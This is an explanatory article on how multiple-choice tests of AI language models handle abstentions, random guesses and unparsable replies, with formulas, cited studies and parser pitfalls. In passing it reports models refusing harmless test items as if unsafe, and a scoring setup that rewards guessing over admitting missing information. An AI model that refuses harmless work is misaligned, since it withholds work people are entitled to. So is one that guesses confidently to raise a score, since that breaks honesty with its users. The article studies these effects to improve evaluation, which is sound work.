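# No-answer replies and random guessing in multiple-choice tests of AI models

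## How a multiple-choice test turns replies into an accuracy score

An AI language model is a program that generates text in reply to text, and multiple-choice tests are among the most common ways to measure what it can do. Each item is a question with a short list of options. One option is correct, and the answer key records which. The others, called distractors, are wrong but plausible enough to attract a test-taker who has misunderstood something. Accuracy is the number of items answered correctly divided by the total number of items. Educational testers call this number-right scoring.

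In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) trace the multiple-choice format to a 1914 Kansas reading test. By their count, 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on its GPT-4 model are multiple-choice, as are 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Much of the format's appeal is that a program can mark the answers.

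Marking is simple when the model's own answer is one of the options, but sometimes it isn't. *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (Igualde-Sáez, Rhomrasi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on problems from the Kangaroo contest, an international mathematics competition for schoolchildren. Two families of models, Mistral AI's Pixtral and Meta's Llama, often replied "No answer" after working out a value that matched none of the options. When they did no working, they tended to pick an option at random. An accuracy score combines the results of both behaviours with those of real solutions.

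### One item from prompt to mark

*M3Kang* (Torres-Camps, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 1,747 Kangaroo problems with five options each. The model receives each problem as a picture and as text, with instructions to explain its reasoning and then give its choice after the word "Answer", as A), B), C), D) or E).

In an invented example, three pencils cost 2 euros, and the model must work out the cost of 27. The options are A) 12, B) 15, C) 18, D) 21 and E) 27, and the key is C. A model that divides 27 by 3 and doubles the result gets 18 and ends its reply with "Answer: C)". A program then compares the last answer letter in the reply with the key. They match, so the item scores 1. Any other letter scores 0. If the program finds no letter, it records an N, for no answer, which also scores 0. The accuracy score is the mean of all the item scores, which Torres-Camps and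 colleagues average over three runs.

Now suppose the model miscalculates and gets 16, which isn't an option. If it replies that no option fits, it scores 0. If it picks a letter uniformly at random, it scores 1 with probability one fifth. If it picks the nearest option, 15, it scores 0, because 15 is a distractor. Only the random pick can score a point, although the working is equally bad in all three cases.

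The tester chooses whether a non-answer scores 0. *JMed48k* (2026), a test drawn from Japanese medical licensing exams, also gives 0 for refusals, unreadable replies and missing outputs, to keep the denominator the same for every model. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) instead used a program that filled in a random option whenever it could find no letter, so a non-answer was scored as a random guess.

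Some testers score a model without a written reply. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, so a tester can show it the item, look up the probabilities of the letters A to E, and take the most probable letter as the model's choice. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) includes one version that compares the logarithms of the letter probabilities and another that compares the average log-probability of the words in each option. Both versions always produce an answer. According to *Beyond Probabilities* (2024), the method is attractive because it guarantees a prediction from the list, while free text is unpredictable. It is still in use in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), which counts an item as correct when the right option has the highest score on its list.

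Because of this guarantee, even a model whose five letter probabilities are almost equal ends up with a "choice". The letter with the highest probability may also differ from the answer the model would have written. *Look at the Text* (2024) cites several findings of this mismatch, especially in models further trained on conversations or safety data.

### Solved, guessed and unanswered items

In the simplest case every item falls into one of three groups. On a share $s$ of the items the model's own work leads it to the right option. On a share $g$ it picks uniformly at random among the $n$ options. On a share $b$ it chooses nothing. The shares add up to one:

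$$s + g + b = 1$$

A solved item earns 1, a guessed item earns $1/n$ on average and an unanswered item earns 0, so the expected accuracy is

$$A = s + \frac{g}{n}$$

A model that guesses on everything has an expected accuracy of $1/n$. This is the chance level, 20% with five options.

If a model solves 40% of the questions on a five-option test and guesses at random on the other 60%, its expected accuracy is 0.40 + 0.60/5 = 0.52, or 52%. If it abstains instead of guessing, it solves the same questions but its accuracy is 40%, twelve percentage points lower.

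Those twelve points are an average, and the actual number varies by chance. On a test of 100 items, the number of correct answers among 60 guesses has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{60 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}$, or about 3, so a score anywhere from 46 to 58 would not be unusual for this model.

Guessing adds less to the score when questions have more options. If a model solves 40% of the questions and guesses on the other 60%, its expected score is 55% with four options and 46% with ten. Wang and colleagues extended most of their questions from four options to ten, partly to reduce lucky guesses. When questions have different numbers of options, the chance level is the average of $1/n$ over all questions, where $n$ is the number of options. For the 3,842 questions in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, the chance level is 25.04%.

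$s$ can't be calculated from $A$ without a further assumption. An accuracy of 52% on five-option items could come from a model that solved 40% and guessed on the rest, from one that solved 52% and abstained on the rest, or from one that guessed on only some of the items it couldn't solve.

### Correcting for chance

The usual assumption is that there are no non-answers. Then $b = 0$ and $g = 1 - s$, and the expected accuracy becomes

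$$A = s + \frac{1 - s}{n} = \frac{1}{n} + s\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{A - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

The right-hand side is the chance-corrected accuracy. It is 0 at the chance level and 1 for a perfect score, and it converts the example's 52% back to 0.32/0.80 = 40%.

Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, the documentation of the Open LLM Leaderboard, prescribes this correction for the leaderboard's multiple-choice tasks. *La Leaderboard* (2025), a ranking for the languages of Spain and Latin America, uses the same formula. *MuseBench* (2026), a test about audiovisual art, applies the correction to each item separately, so a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores $-1/(n-1)$, which is $-1/4$ with five options. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, defines the correction directly in those points. Correcting each item separately works even when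 items have different numbers of options. When all items have the same number of options and every item is answered, the correction cannot change the order of the models, because it only rescales the scores and shifts them by a constant.

Correcting scores for guessing began in school testing. Frary (1988) explains the reasoning in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*. If a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly, then guessing on five-option items produces about four wrong answers for each right one. The tester therefore estimates the number of lucky guesses as a quarter of the wrong answers and subtracts it from the number of right answers. In Frary's example, a test-taker gets 25 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 13 blanks on a 50-item test, so the corrected score is 25 − 12/4 = 22.

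Put the same test through the accuracy formula and something goes wrong. Accuracy is 25/50, the formula gives 0.375, and 0.375 of 50 items is 18.75. The missing 3.25 points are a quarter of the 13 blanks. Accuracy lumps blanks together with wrong answers, so the correction removes lucky hits that would have accompanied 13 failed guesses, and nobody made those guesses. In general, with non-answers present, the chance-corrected accuracy has an expected value of

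$$s - \frac{b}{n-1}$$

For five-option items this gives:

| Solved ($s$) | Guessed ($g$) | Unanswered ($b$) | Expected accuracy | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 52% | 40% |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 46% | 32.5% |
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 12% | −10% |

The first three models solve the same share of the test. The correction is exact for the one that never abstains, but it lowers the score of the one that abstains most to 25%. In this simple account, a reader who doesn't know $b$ can only place the solved share between the chance-corrected accuracy and the raw accuracy. For a published accuracy of 52%, that range is 40% to 52%.

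Uniform guessing is also an assumption, and Balepur and colleagues list work showing that models favour certain letters and positions. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model that answers A whenever it is stuck still gets $1/n$ of those items right on average. If A is correct on 30% of them, the model gets 30%, and the corrected score still includes part of that as if it were ability. One safeguard, used in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, is to report the chance level alongside the score of a rule that picks the option most often correct in the training data, without using the question.

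### Mistakes that are not guesses

The weakest part of the account is the assumption that a model either guesses or gives no answer when it doesn't solve a question. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the same assumption about human test-takers "usually totally implausible".

The correction for guessing can fail in either direction. Frary describes a test-taker who can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option items and guesses among the remaining three. This test-taker can expect 5 right and 10 wrong, for a corrected score of 5 − 10/3, or about 1.67. Blind guessing would average zero, so the test-taker still gets some credit for partial knowledge. A test-taker who firmly believes a wrong option is correct misses the item every time and loses a further third of a point, despite not having guessed.

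Models also make consistent mistakes. A model that misreads a diagram the same way on every attempt will reach the same wrong value, and a good distractor often matches that value. Igualde-Sáez and colleagues found that two of their strongest models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL 2.5 72B, both failed on 29.1% of the items. Individually, they failed on about 42% and 44%, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on only about 19%. The larger overlap only suggests that the models make the same mistakes, since they would also fail together if both guessed on the same hard items. Evidence that they chose the same wrong options would be stronger.

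Consistent mistakes add a fourth share, $m$, which earns nothing. Expected accuracy is still $s + g/n$, and chance-corrected accuracy is now $s - (b + m)/(n-1)$. A model that solves 40% of a five-option test and is consistently wrong on the rest scores 40% raw and 25% corrected, the same as a model that solves 40% and abstains on the rest. The range for $s$ still holds with this fourth share. However, guessing after eliminating options invalidates the lower end of the range, because such guesses succeed more often than one time in $n$.

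### Above the solved share, below the chance level

Guessing raises accuracy by $g/n$ above the share of items the model solved. Items without an answer don't get this gain, so enough of them can push accuracy below the chance level. In the last row of the table, a model that solves a tenth of the items scores 12%, well below a model that solves none and guesses at random on every item.

Torres-Camps and colleagues report such scores on the English version of their five-option test: 8.9% for a small model named MoonDream, 15.3% for the smallest of three Gemma models from Google, and 18.8% for each of the other two. They attribute these scores to replies that didn't follow the required format. The simple account gives a rough check on this explanation. If a model's choices are at least as accurate as uniform guesses, then $A$ is at least $(1-b)/n$, so the non-answer rate $b$ must be at least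 $1 - nA$. That minimum is 55% for MoonDream but only 6% for the two Gemma models at 18.8%, whose scores are barely below chance.

In their conclusion, Torres-Camps and colleagues also suggest that limited training in reasoning is the likely cause. That explains less, because a model that cannot reason at all but reliably names a letter should score near 20%, unless it favors the distractors over the correct answer.

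The Llama models tested by Igualde-Sáez and colleagues are a similar case. The version with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 14.0% on items with images and 15.8% on items without. If every item had five options, a score of 14.0% would require either non-answers on at least 30% of the image items or many consistent mistakes. The "No answer" replies make the first explanation plausible.

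Non-answers also distort scores that are far above chance and look normal. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice statistics questions and marked every non-answer as wrong. Four models tied at 67.1%, or 49 right answers each. GPT-5 got 7 wrong and left 17 unanswered, Claude 4 got 16 wrong and left 8 unanswered, and GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 2.5 each got 19 wrong and left 5 unanswered. If all four had guessed on their unanswered items, with a one-in-four chance of being right, GPT-5 would have scored about 73% and the others 69% or 70%. The models had good reason not to answer some of these items, which depended on the result of an earlier question they had not seen.

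## Sorting the replies that choose no option

A non-answer is any reply from which the tester can't get exactly one listed option. For example, the model may have calculated 16 euros when that wasn't an option, or its reply may never have arrived. Both score 0, but only the first is evidence about the model's arithmetic, so the tester has to sort non-answers by cause before drawing conclusions from them.

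### The Kangaroo study

Igualde-Sáez and colleagues gave nine models Kangaroo test papers from 2014 to 2024 in English, French, Spanish and Catalan. They put each question in a separate prompt, written in the question's language, that asked for an explanation before the final answer. They distinguish three types of response: correct answers supported by reasoning, wrong answers despite reasoning, and no answer. A reply that names an option without any reasoning fits none of these types, although they report such replies too.

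To check whether the models had memorised old contest papers, Igualde-Sáez and colleagues also tested them on a new contest held in the Valencia region in early April. In this test, Pixtral and Llama replied "No answer" when their result matched no option, and picked an option at random when they skipped the reasoning.

This evidence is thin. It consists of a few sentences about one contest, with no count of the "No answer" replies and no explanation of how the researchers recognised a random pick. They don't quote the prompt either, so it isn't clear whether the models were allowed to abstain. The prompts were in the language of the questions, so the English words "No answer" may be a translation or a label from the marking program.

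The abstract also describes the behaviour differently. According to it, Pixtral and Llama often fall back on "heuristics or randomness" when they can't match their result to an option, so a failed match leads to a guess. Igualde-Sáez, Rhomrasi and Ahsini kept this wording when the study appeared in *The Journal of Supercomputing* in 2026. Perhaps the models sometimes guess and sometimes abstain after a failed match, but without counts we can't know how often they do each.

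Igualde-Sáez and colleagues also report inconsistent accuracy figures for Llama 3.2 90B, the larger of the two Llama models. Their table gives 15.0% on items with images and 16.5% on items without, but their text gives 20%. The 20% is probably a plain average of the model's eight results, with and without images in each of four languages, which comes to 19.8%. The table seems to weight the languages differently. An average of three parts Catalan to one part Spanish reproduces all 18 of its figures, two for each model, to within a quarter of a percentage point, so English and French items seem to count for little or nothing there.

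Llama 90B did not score below chance in every language. On items without images, it scored 31.9% in English, 22.0% in French, 21.1% in Spanish and 14.9% in Catalan. If non-answers explain the low score, they may occur mainly with Catalan prompts.

Unanswered items also drop out of the study's comparison of which models succeed and fail on the same questions. This probably makes little difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL 2.5 72B. For Llama, it could remove a large part of the test, and the comparison would then cover only the items on which Llama chose an option.

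### Coverage and scores below chance

Coverage is the share of items on which the model chose an option. A model with a five-option accuracy of 14%, the smaller Llama's score on items with images, could have almost any coverage, as these four invented models show:

| Solved | Guessed | Consistently wrong | Unanswered | Coverage | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 70% | 14% |
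| 5% | 45% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 14% |
| 14% | 0% | 0% | 86% | 14% | 14% |
| 0% | 70% | 30% | 0% | 100% | 14% |

The model in the top row often answers, but only by guessing. The model in the third row never guesses, and all the answers it gives are correct. The two models have the same accuracy, but someone who wants homework help would much prefer the third-row model.

Still, a score below chance does put limits on the coverage $c$. Every right answer is an answered item, so coverage must be at least $A$. The upper limit follows from the minimum non-answer rate of $1 - nA$ in the M3Kang example: if the model does no worse than chance on the items it answers, coverage can be at most $nA$. Together:

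$$A \le c \le nA$$

If a model scores 14% on a test with five options, its coverage is between 14% and 70%. The upper limit is informative only for scores below the chance level of 20%, because at or above that level it is 100%.

The upper limit does not hold for the fourth model in the table, because that model is consistently wrong on 30% of the items. A low score is therefore a reason to count the non-answers, but it can't replace the count.

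With the count in hand, the tester can recover the solved share, provided that every answered item was either solved or guessed uniformly. The solved and guessed shares then satisfy $s + g = c$ and $s + g/n = A$, which gives

$$s = \frac{nA - c}{n - 1}$$

At 14% accuracy and 50% coverage, $s$ is (0.70 − 0.50)/4, or 5%, as in the second row. This is Frary's correction again.

Chance can also produce a low score. A model that guesses on every question in a 30-question Kangaroo paper has an expected score of 20%, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so 14% on a single paper would not be unusual. The same score on a test of several hundred questions would be hard to explain by chance.

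An older Kangaroo study, *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* (Cherian, Peng and colleagues, 2024), gives a clearer case. It used 840 five-option problems from the American contest. Salesforce's XGen-MM, a small open model, scored 8.0%. If its choices were at least as accurate as random guesses, which are right 20% of the time, it chose an option on at most about 40% of the problems. Cherian and colleagues report that the open models they tested either picked wrong options or, in many cases, ignored the instructions and produced invalid output.

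Conejero, who co-wrote the multilingual Kangaroo study, describes an earlier mathematics test in Catalan on which the model ALIA scored below random guessing and often failed to give complete reasoning. This would be consistent with many replies choosing no option, though a reply with incomplete reasoning can still end with an answer letter.

### Four failures on one item

Cherian and colleagues print full replies to some of their problems, and one item shows that marks can poorly reflect what the models did. The task is to find an angle in a semicircle, and the options are 9° (the correct answer), 11°, 16°, 17.5° and 18°.

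Claude 3 Opus calculated 6°, wrote that this wasn't an option, and chose the closest one, 9°, which scored a point. GPT-4o chose 17.5° after several steps that don't lead to that value. Gemini 1.5 Pro arrived at 38° and ended its reply without choosing a letter. XGen-MM arrived at 80° and replied that the correct answer was not among the options.

None of the four solved the problem. Claude's reply is a forced choice, meaning that the model picked a listed option although its own work supported none of them. XGen-MM's is an abstention, meaning that the model chose no option. Gemini's falls between the two, because it gives a definite answer but shows no comparison with the listed options. Here the forced choice earned credit and the abstention didn't, although XGen-MM was right that its result matched no option.

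Cherian and colleagues code a non-answer as K if the reply contains several options or none that their program can extract, and as −1 if the model declines to answer. Both count as wrong. XGen-MM's reply could reasonably get either code, because it contains no extractable option and declines to pick one. A finer set of classes avoids this ambiguity.

### Seven classes of reply

The examples below are invented replies to the pencil problem, in which 27 pencils cost 18 euros and the options are 12, 15, 18, 21 and 27.

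| Class | Example reply | What it shows about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Derived answer not listed | "The pencils cost 16 euros. No option matches." | It worked out a value and compared it with the list. Either the work or the item is faulty. |
| "I don't know" | "I can't determine the answer." | It declined. How far it got is unknown. |
| Safety refusal | "I can't help with this image." | It took a harmless item for a harmful one. This is no evidence about arithmetic. |
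| Cut off by the length limit | "Three pencils cost 2 euros, so 27 pencils cost" | It ran out of room, possibly on the way to 18. |
| Several letters | "It is B or C." | It narrowed the list without settling, or misread the instructions. |
| Option text without a letter | "The pencils cost 18 euros." | It chose an option and ignored the format. |
| Blank | An empty reply | Nothing, until the tester finds out why it is empty. |

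It helps to sort in a fixed order, starting with causes that don't require any judgement about the wording:

1. If there is no text, the reply is blank. Check the log for a network error or a content filter, and record which it was.
2. If the model hit the length limit before stating a choice, the reply is cut off.
3. If the reply identifies exactly one option, by letter or by wording, it is an answer. Move it out of the non-answers and mark it against the key.
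4. If it names several options and never settles on one, it belongs under several letters.
5. In the remaining replies the model usually declined to choose. Sort them by the reason it gave: an unlisted value, a safety concern, or neither.

If a reply gives only a bare "No answer" as its conclusion, the tester should read the text above it. If the model derived a value that isn't among the options, as Pixtral and Llama often did, the reply goes in the top row of the table. If there is no working, it goes with "I don't know". An unlisted value without any comment, such as Gemini's 38°, also fits the top row best, but the tester should flag it because the reply doesn't show that the model rejected the listed options.

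Only the top three classes are abstentions. A model that reached its output limit did not decline to answer, and a model that wrote "18 euros" did answer. If the marking program finds no option in that reply, the reply is unparsed, which is as much the program's fault as the model's.

Step 3 sometimes finds a letter that contradicts the reply's text. In another problem from Cherian and colleagues, XGen-MM calculated an angle of 90 degrees and gave option E as the match, although option E was 36. The reply counts as an answer because it contains one letter, but the tester may want to note it as a probable forced choice.

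A reply that contains several letters may still choose one option. A model may write "B" early on, find a mistake, and finish with "C". *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) describes a test in which the program takes the last answer it finds, because the model may have revised its reasoning, and separately records replies with more than one label. Testers can use that record to check whether the last letter was the final choice.

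Derived answers that aren't listed should also be checked because the test item itself may be wrong. McGee and colleagues reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one of their 15 models had answered correctly, and found two errors in the answer key of a high-school exam. The same check could find questions whose correct answer is missing from the options. If several unrelated models all calculate that the pencils cost 16 euros and say that no option matches, someone should recalculate the price.

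### When one label covers several causes

Many testers put every reply they can't mark into a single category. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested whether models change a correct answer when the prompt names someone who chose a wrong one. They call a reply invalid if it is a refusal, contains no letter, contains several incompatible letters without a final answer, or contains a letter that isn't on the item's list. They instructed the model to choose exactly one option and write only its letter.

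In prompts that attributed a wrong answer to an expert, a majority, a student or another AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave invalid replies 11.0% of the time, compared with 0.2% for Gemma 4 31B and 0.0% for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B. Claude's invalid replies could be admissions that it didn't know the answer, but they could equally be refusals, or explanations that reached the cap on reply length before giving a letter.

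Across all four models, the rate of invalid replies also fell from 4.9% when the prompt contained only the question to 2.0% when it added that a subject expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The hint may have led models to choose that option when they would otherwise have chosen none. To test this, Ravikiran and Vohra would need to know how the models answered each item with the hint after giving an invalid reply without it, but they note that they have no full table of such transitions.

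### Wrong answers, no conclusion and no response

McGee and colleagues are more careful with their 73 multiple-choice statistics questions. Besides right and wrong answers they count "no conclusion", where the model wrote something but gave no definite answer, and "no response", where the reply was blank. Five of the 15 models show how much the mix varies. The last column divides right answers by all answered items:

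| Model | Correct | Wrong | No conclusion | No response | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 78.1% | 21.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 9.6% | 19.2% | 4.1% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 64.4% | 19.2% | 16.4% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| Grok 2-vision | 63.0% | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 54.8% | 20.5% | 4.1% | 20.5% | 72.7% |

Gemini 2.0 has the lowest accuracy of all 15 models, but it left 15 of the 73 questions blank. On the questions it answered, it matched GPT-5.1 and did better than three other models, including Grok 2-vision, which scores eight points higher when all 73 questions are counted. McGee and colleagues attribute blanks to a connection error or a content filter. A connection error would have nothing to do with the model's skill in statistics, and running those questions again might remove much of Gemini's deficit.

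The last column has its own bias, because models don't skip questions at random. GPT-5 may reach 87.5% partly by skipping the hardest questions. Its accuracy on answered questions shows how far to trust the answers it gives, but not how well it would do if it had to answer every question.

McGee and colleagues define "no conclusion" in two ways. In their methods, it means that the model recognised that it lacked necessary information, such as an image it couldn't interpret or a result from an earlier question. In their results, it means that the model reasoned through the question but couldn't reach a conclusion. The second definition would cover both a model that correctly points out a missing graph and one that gets stuck halfway through a calculation. An eighth class, "information missing", is worth adding for tests with pictures or linked questions, with an example such as "This question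 refers to a table that I can't see."

The distinction would matter on the high-school exam, where seven questions depended on earlier results the models didn't have. Grok 4.3 answered every multiple-choice question and got 21 of 25 right, the best score of any model. If all seven linked questions were multiple-choice, it must have got at least three of them right without the earlier results. It may have guessed, worked backwards from the options, or been trained on the 2011 exam. Replying that information was missing would have been more accurate but would have led to a lower score.

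### Replies that the right answer is missing

Researchers had noticed models rejecting every option well before the Kangaroo study. *Make a Choice! Knowledge Base Question Answering with In-Context Learning* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that answers factual questions from a database. A smaller program ranked possible answers, and GPT-3.5 then chose among the top four by letter. When the prompt asked only for the choice, 3.50% of the replies contained no letter that the system could match. This rose to 6.43% when the prompt also asked for an explanation.

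Tan and colleagues read the unmatched replies from the version of the system with the most training data. Without explanations, all of these replies stated that the correct answer was not among the options, and some offered an alternative. With explanations, 40.9% stated that the correct answer was missing, 16.7% gave more than one letter, and another 16.7% gave the text of an option without its letter. Tan and colleagues mention four types of reply but describe only three, which leaves the remaining quarter unaccounted for.

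If this breakdown holds for the other versions of the system too, replies that the right answer was missing made up about 2.6% of all replies with explanations (40.9% of 6.43%), against 3.5% without. In that case, the increase in non-answers came from other kinds of reply, at least some of them failures of format. Without sorting, the increase would have looked like growing caution and seemed to support the Kangaroo finding that models which reason are more likely to reject the listed options.

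A few replies, at most 0.14%, named a letter that wasn't on the list. Tan and colleagues think this was another way of rejecting every option. It might also be a slip, so a tester would do better to count these replies separately unless the surrounding text rejects every option.

In the finished system, whenever GPT-3.5 gave no usable letter, Tan and colleagues substituted the ranking program's top answer. That makes sense in a product that has to answer, but a test would then score the program's answer instead of the model's objection. Some of those objections may have been correct, since the ranking program could easily leave the right answer out of its top four. To find out how often a model is right to reject a list, a tester needs items known to lack the right answer.

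## Extracting the answer and handling replies that cannot be read

Reading every reply in a test with thousands of items would take too long, so testers use a parser, a program that looks for the chosen option in each reply. The parser may find no option, which makes the reply unparsed, or it may find an option the model didn't choose. The second error is harder to notice because unparsed replies can be counted, while a misread reply is scored as an ordinary right or wrong answer.

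### From closing phrase to letter

To make the answer easy to extract, the tester asks the model to end its reply with a fixed phrase. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, Wang and colleagues ask for "The answer is (X)" and show the model worked examples that end this way. Their parser then searches the reply using regular expressions, which describe patterns of text. It looks first for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J and, if it finds nothing, for "Answer:" followed by a letter.

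Some models, especially small ones, know the answer but don't state it in the requested form. A more tolerant parser for the same test might try six patterns in turn and stop at the first match:

1. a letter with punctuation at the start of one of the last five lines, such as "C." or "C)"
2. the requested phrase, "answer is (C)"
3. a letter alone in brackets
4. "choice C" or "option C"
5. "final answer: C"
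6. any letter followed by punctuation

Such a parser also needs exceptions, because many replies open with "A: Let's think step by step", which the sixth pattern would otherwise record as a choice of A.

The order in which the parser tries its patterns also matters. In the pencil problem, a model may write "The answer is (C)" and then go through the options again on separate lines, ending with "E) 27 would be one euro per pencil." Because the pattern for line openings comes first, the parser could record E even though the reply contains the phrase the prompt asked for. A safer parser searches for the requested phrase first and tries the other patterns only when that phrase is missing.

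None of the six patterns matches "The pencils cost 18 euros", which states an option without its letter. To identify the option, the parser has to compare the reply with the text of the options, or the tester has to pass it to a second model.

Other parsers are much stricter. Weights & Biases' *eval_multi_choice* looks for a single pattern, "Final Answer:" followed by a letter from A to F, and raises an error if the pattern is missing. That makes failures hard to overlook, unless the rest of the program skips items with errors and so silently leaves them out of the average.

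### Abstentions that look like answers

The looser a pattern is, the more likely it is to find a letter in a reply that chose nothing. Strict patterns can have this problem as well, as these invented replies show:

| Reply | Rule | Letter recorded | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I get 16 euros, so none of A to E fits." | Last capital letter from A to E that stands alone | E | None |
| "I can't determine the answer." | Any capital letter from A to J that stands alone | I | None |
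| "Final Answer: Cannot be determined" | "Final Answer:" and a letter from A to F, in either case | C | None |
| "The answer is Bolivia." | "answer is" and a letter, with no check on what follows | B | Bolivia, which is option D |

The second row shows a risk in ten-option tests, where the English word "I" is also an option letter. The third row uses the Weights & Biases pattern, which ignores case and doesn't check whether the letter is the start of a word.

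Torres-Camps and colleagues score the last answer string in each reply on their Kangaroo test, so their parser would record "none of A) to E) fits" as E. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the five letters, one in five such replies earns a point, the same average score as guessing. The model's coverage is also too high, because the parser counts an abstention as a choice.

One remedy is to check a reply for abstentions before looking for an answer letter. HackerNoon's *Deductive Verification of Chain of Thought Reasoning* describes a parser that first searches the last three non-empty lines of a reply for wording such as "we cannot answer this question". If it finds any, it records "No answer!"; otherwise it looks for an answer. Restricting the check to the last lines helps because a model may write "we cannot answer this yet" halfway through a solution that it later finishes.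 The list of phrases still has to suit the test, since "None of the above" is an abstention on most items but a proper answer on items that list it as an option.

### A second model as reader

A language model can extract answers from replies whose wording a pattern doesn't cover. FlagEvalMM, a toolkit for testing models on images and text, includes a prompt that tells a second model to extract the answer from a reply and to output the letter if the answer is a choice. A prompt like this also needs to specify an output for replies that choose no option. Otherwise, the second model may output a letter even for a reply such as "No option matches".

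*MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (Ghahroodi, Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is a test of about 7,500 Persian and 3,000 English exam questions with pictures. When pattern matching finds no option in a reply, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, infers the choice. It also records whether the reply reports a missing or incorrect image, or shows that the tested model didn't understand the question.

These extra labels were useful in an experiment that replaced each picture with an unrelated one. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 12.1% of the Persian items right, about half of GPT-4o's 24.7%, but it detected the wrong pictures more often. Its lower score probably came partly from declining to answer questions that no longer made sense. One drawback of the design is that GPT-4o-mini helped to read its own replies, because it was also one of the models tested.

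*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025) compared extraction methods with human readings of the same replies. Pattern matching often scored the models too low because it missed answers that people could find. Extractor models also made systematic errors, and sometimes they answered the question themselves instead of reporting the answer given in the reply. If an extractor solves the pencil problem and records C for a reply that ended at 16 euros, the model gets a point that the extractor earned. A tester can make this less likely by giving the extractor the reply and the options, but not the question or the answer key.

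The same comparison found that strict format instructions in the prompt make the answer easier to extract, but models reason better when they can write freely. A tester who tightens the format to reduce unparsed replies may therefore cause the model to solve fewer items.

Asking a second model whether the reply is correct is riskier still. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, initially used a judge model this way on MMMLU, a four-option test available in many languages. On a sample of replies, the judge accepted 66.0% and human reviewers only 37.9%. The judge accepted 55 replies in which the reviewer had marked the chosen option as wrong. The errors also distorted comparisons between languages. The gap in accuracy between English and Hindi questions was 3.8 percentage points when the judge marked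 the replies and 19.8 points when a program compared the chosen letter with the key.

Yeom and colleagues switched to comparing letters, which agreed with the reviewers in 98.1% of cases about whether the chosen option was right. That figure is slightly inflated because they settled the extraction rules after the reviewers had finished, but the gap between the two methods is too large for this to be a likely explanation.

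### How often patterns fail

Yeom and colleagues report parsing failures in unusual detail. They collected 345,600 replies to MMMLU items in six languages from ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The parser's first patterns matched 94.1% of the replies, and a fallback rule, which accepts a letter that fills the whole first line, recovered another 4.3%. The parser could not extract an option from the remaining 1.5% (5,237 replies), which scored zero. This failure rate was 4.2% for the worst model and varied little between languages.

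Yeom and colleagues got this low rate after regenerating Qwen3-8B's replies with its reasoning turned off. The model normally writes out its reasoning before answering, and with a limit of 256 tokens (the word fragments that models write in), two-thirds of its original replies stopped before the reasoning was finished. If the researchers had kept those replies, the model's score would have depended mostly on the length limit.

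Ghahroodi and colleagues report that their patterns found no option in about half of all cases. Their Persian test included conditions with no picture, where the sensible reply was often that a picture was needed. The MMMLU prompt asked for the option letter at the start of the reply, where a pattern can easily find it. The models in the Persian test therefore weren't necessarily worse at following instructions than those tested on MMMLU. A failure rate depends on the combination of prompt, parser and model, so it doesn't carry over from one test to another.

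The Kangaroo results of Torres-Camps and colleagues are an example of poor fit. The researchers explain that MoonDream and the Gemma models scored below chance because they did not follow the format, and the scores lend this some support. The Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters got the same score, whereas accuracy in the Qwen family rose from 30.3% at 3 billion parameters to 40.0% at 7 billion. If the Gemma scores measured mathematical ability, the larger model should probably have done better.

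Because of these low scores, Torres-Camps and colleagues ran the Gemma models only in English, so the comparison across languages has no Gemma scores. Reading a few dozen of the failed replies, or running a more tolerant parser over them, would have shown whether the models had reached answers that the program missed.

### What an unparsed reply should score

Once the parser has done what it can, the tester has to decide what the remaining replies are worth. Suppose that $U$ of $N$ replies are unparsed and that $R$ of the others are correct. Marking the unparsed replies wrong gives a score of $R/N$. Dropping them gives $R/(N-U)$. Filling in a random option for each gives, on average,

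$$\frac{R + U/n}{N}$$

where $n$ is the number of options. Each treatment makes a different assumption about what the model would have got right if its replies had been readable: nothing, the same share as on the readable items, or one item in $n$.

Dropping unparsed replies favours a model that often fails to give a readable reply on hard items. Suppose a test has 1,000 ten-option items, 600 easy and 400 hard, and two models can each correctly answer 90% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones. The first model always gives a readable reply and scores 66%. The second reaches its output limit on half of the hard items, so 200 of its replies are unparsed. It gets 540 easy items and 60 hard ones right, which is 75% of the 800 replies left after dropping.

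| Treatment of the 200 unparsed replies | Score of the second model |
|---|---|
| Mark wrong | 60% |
| Fill in a random option | 62% on average |
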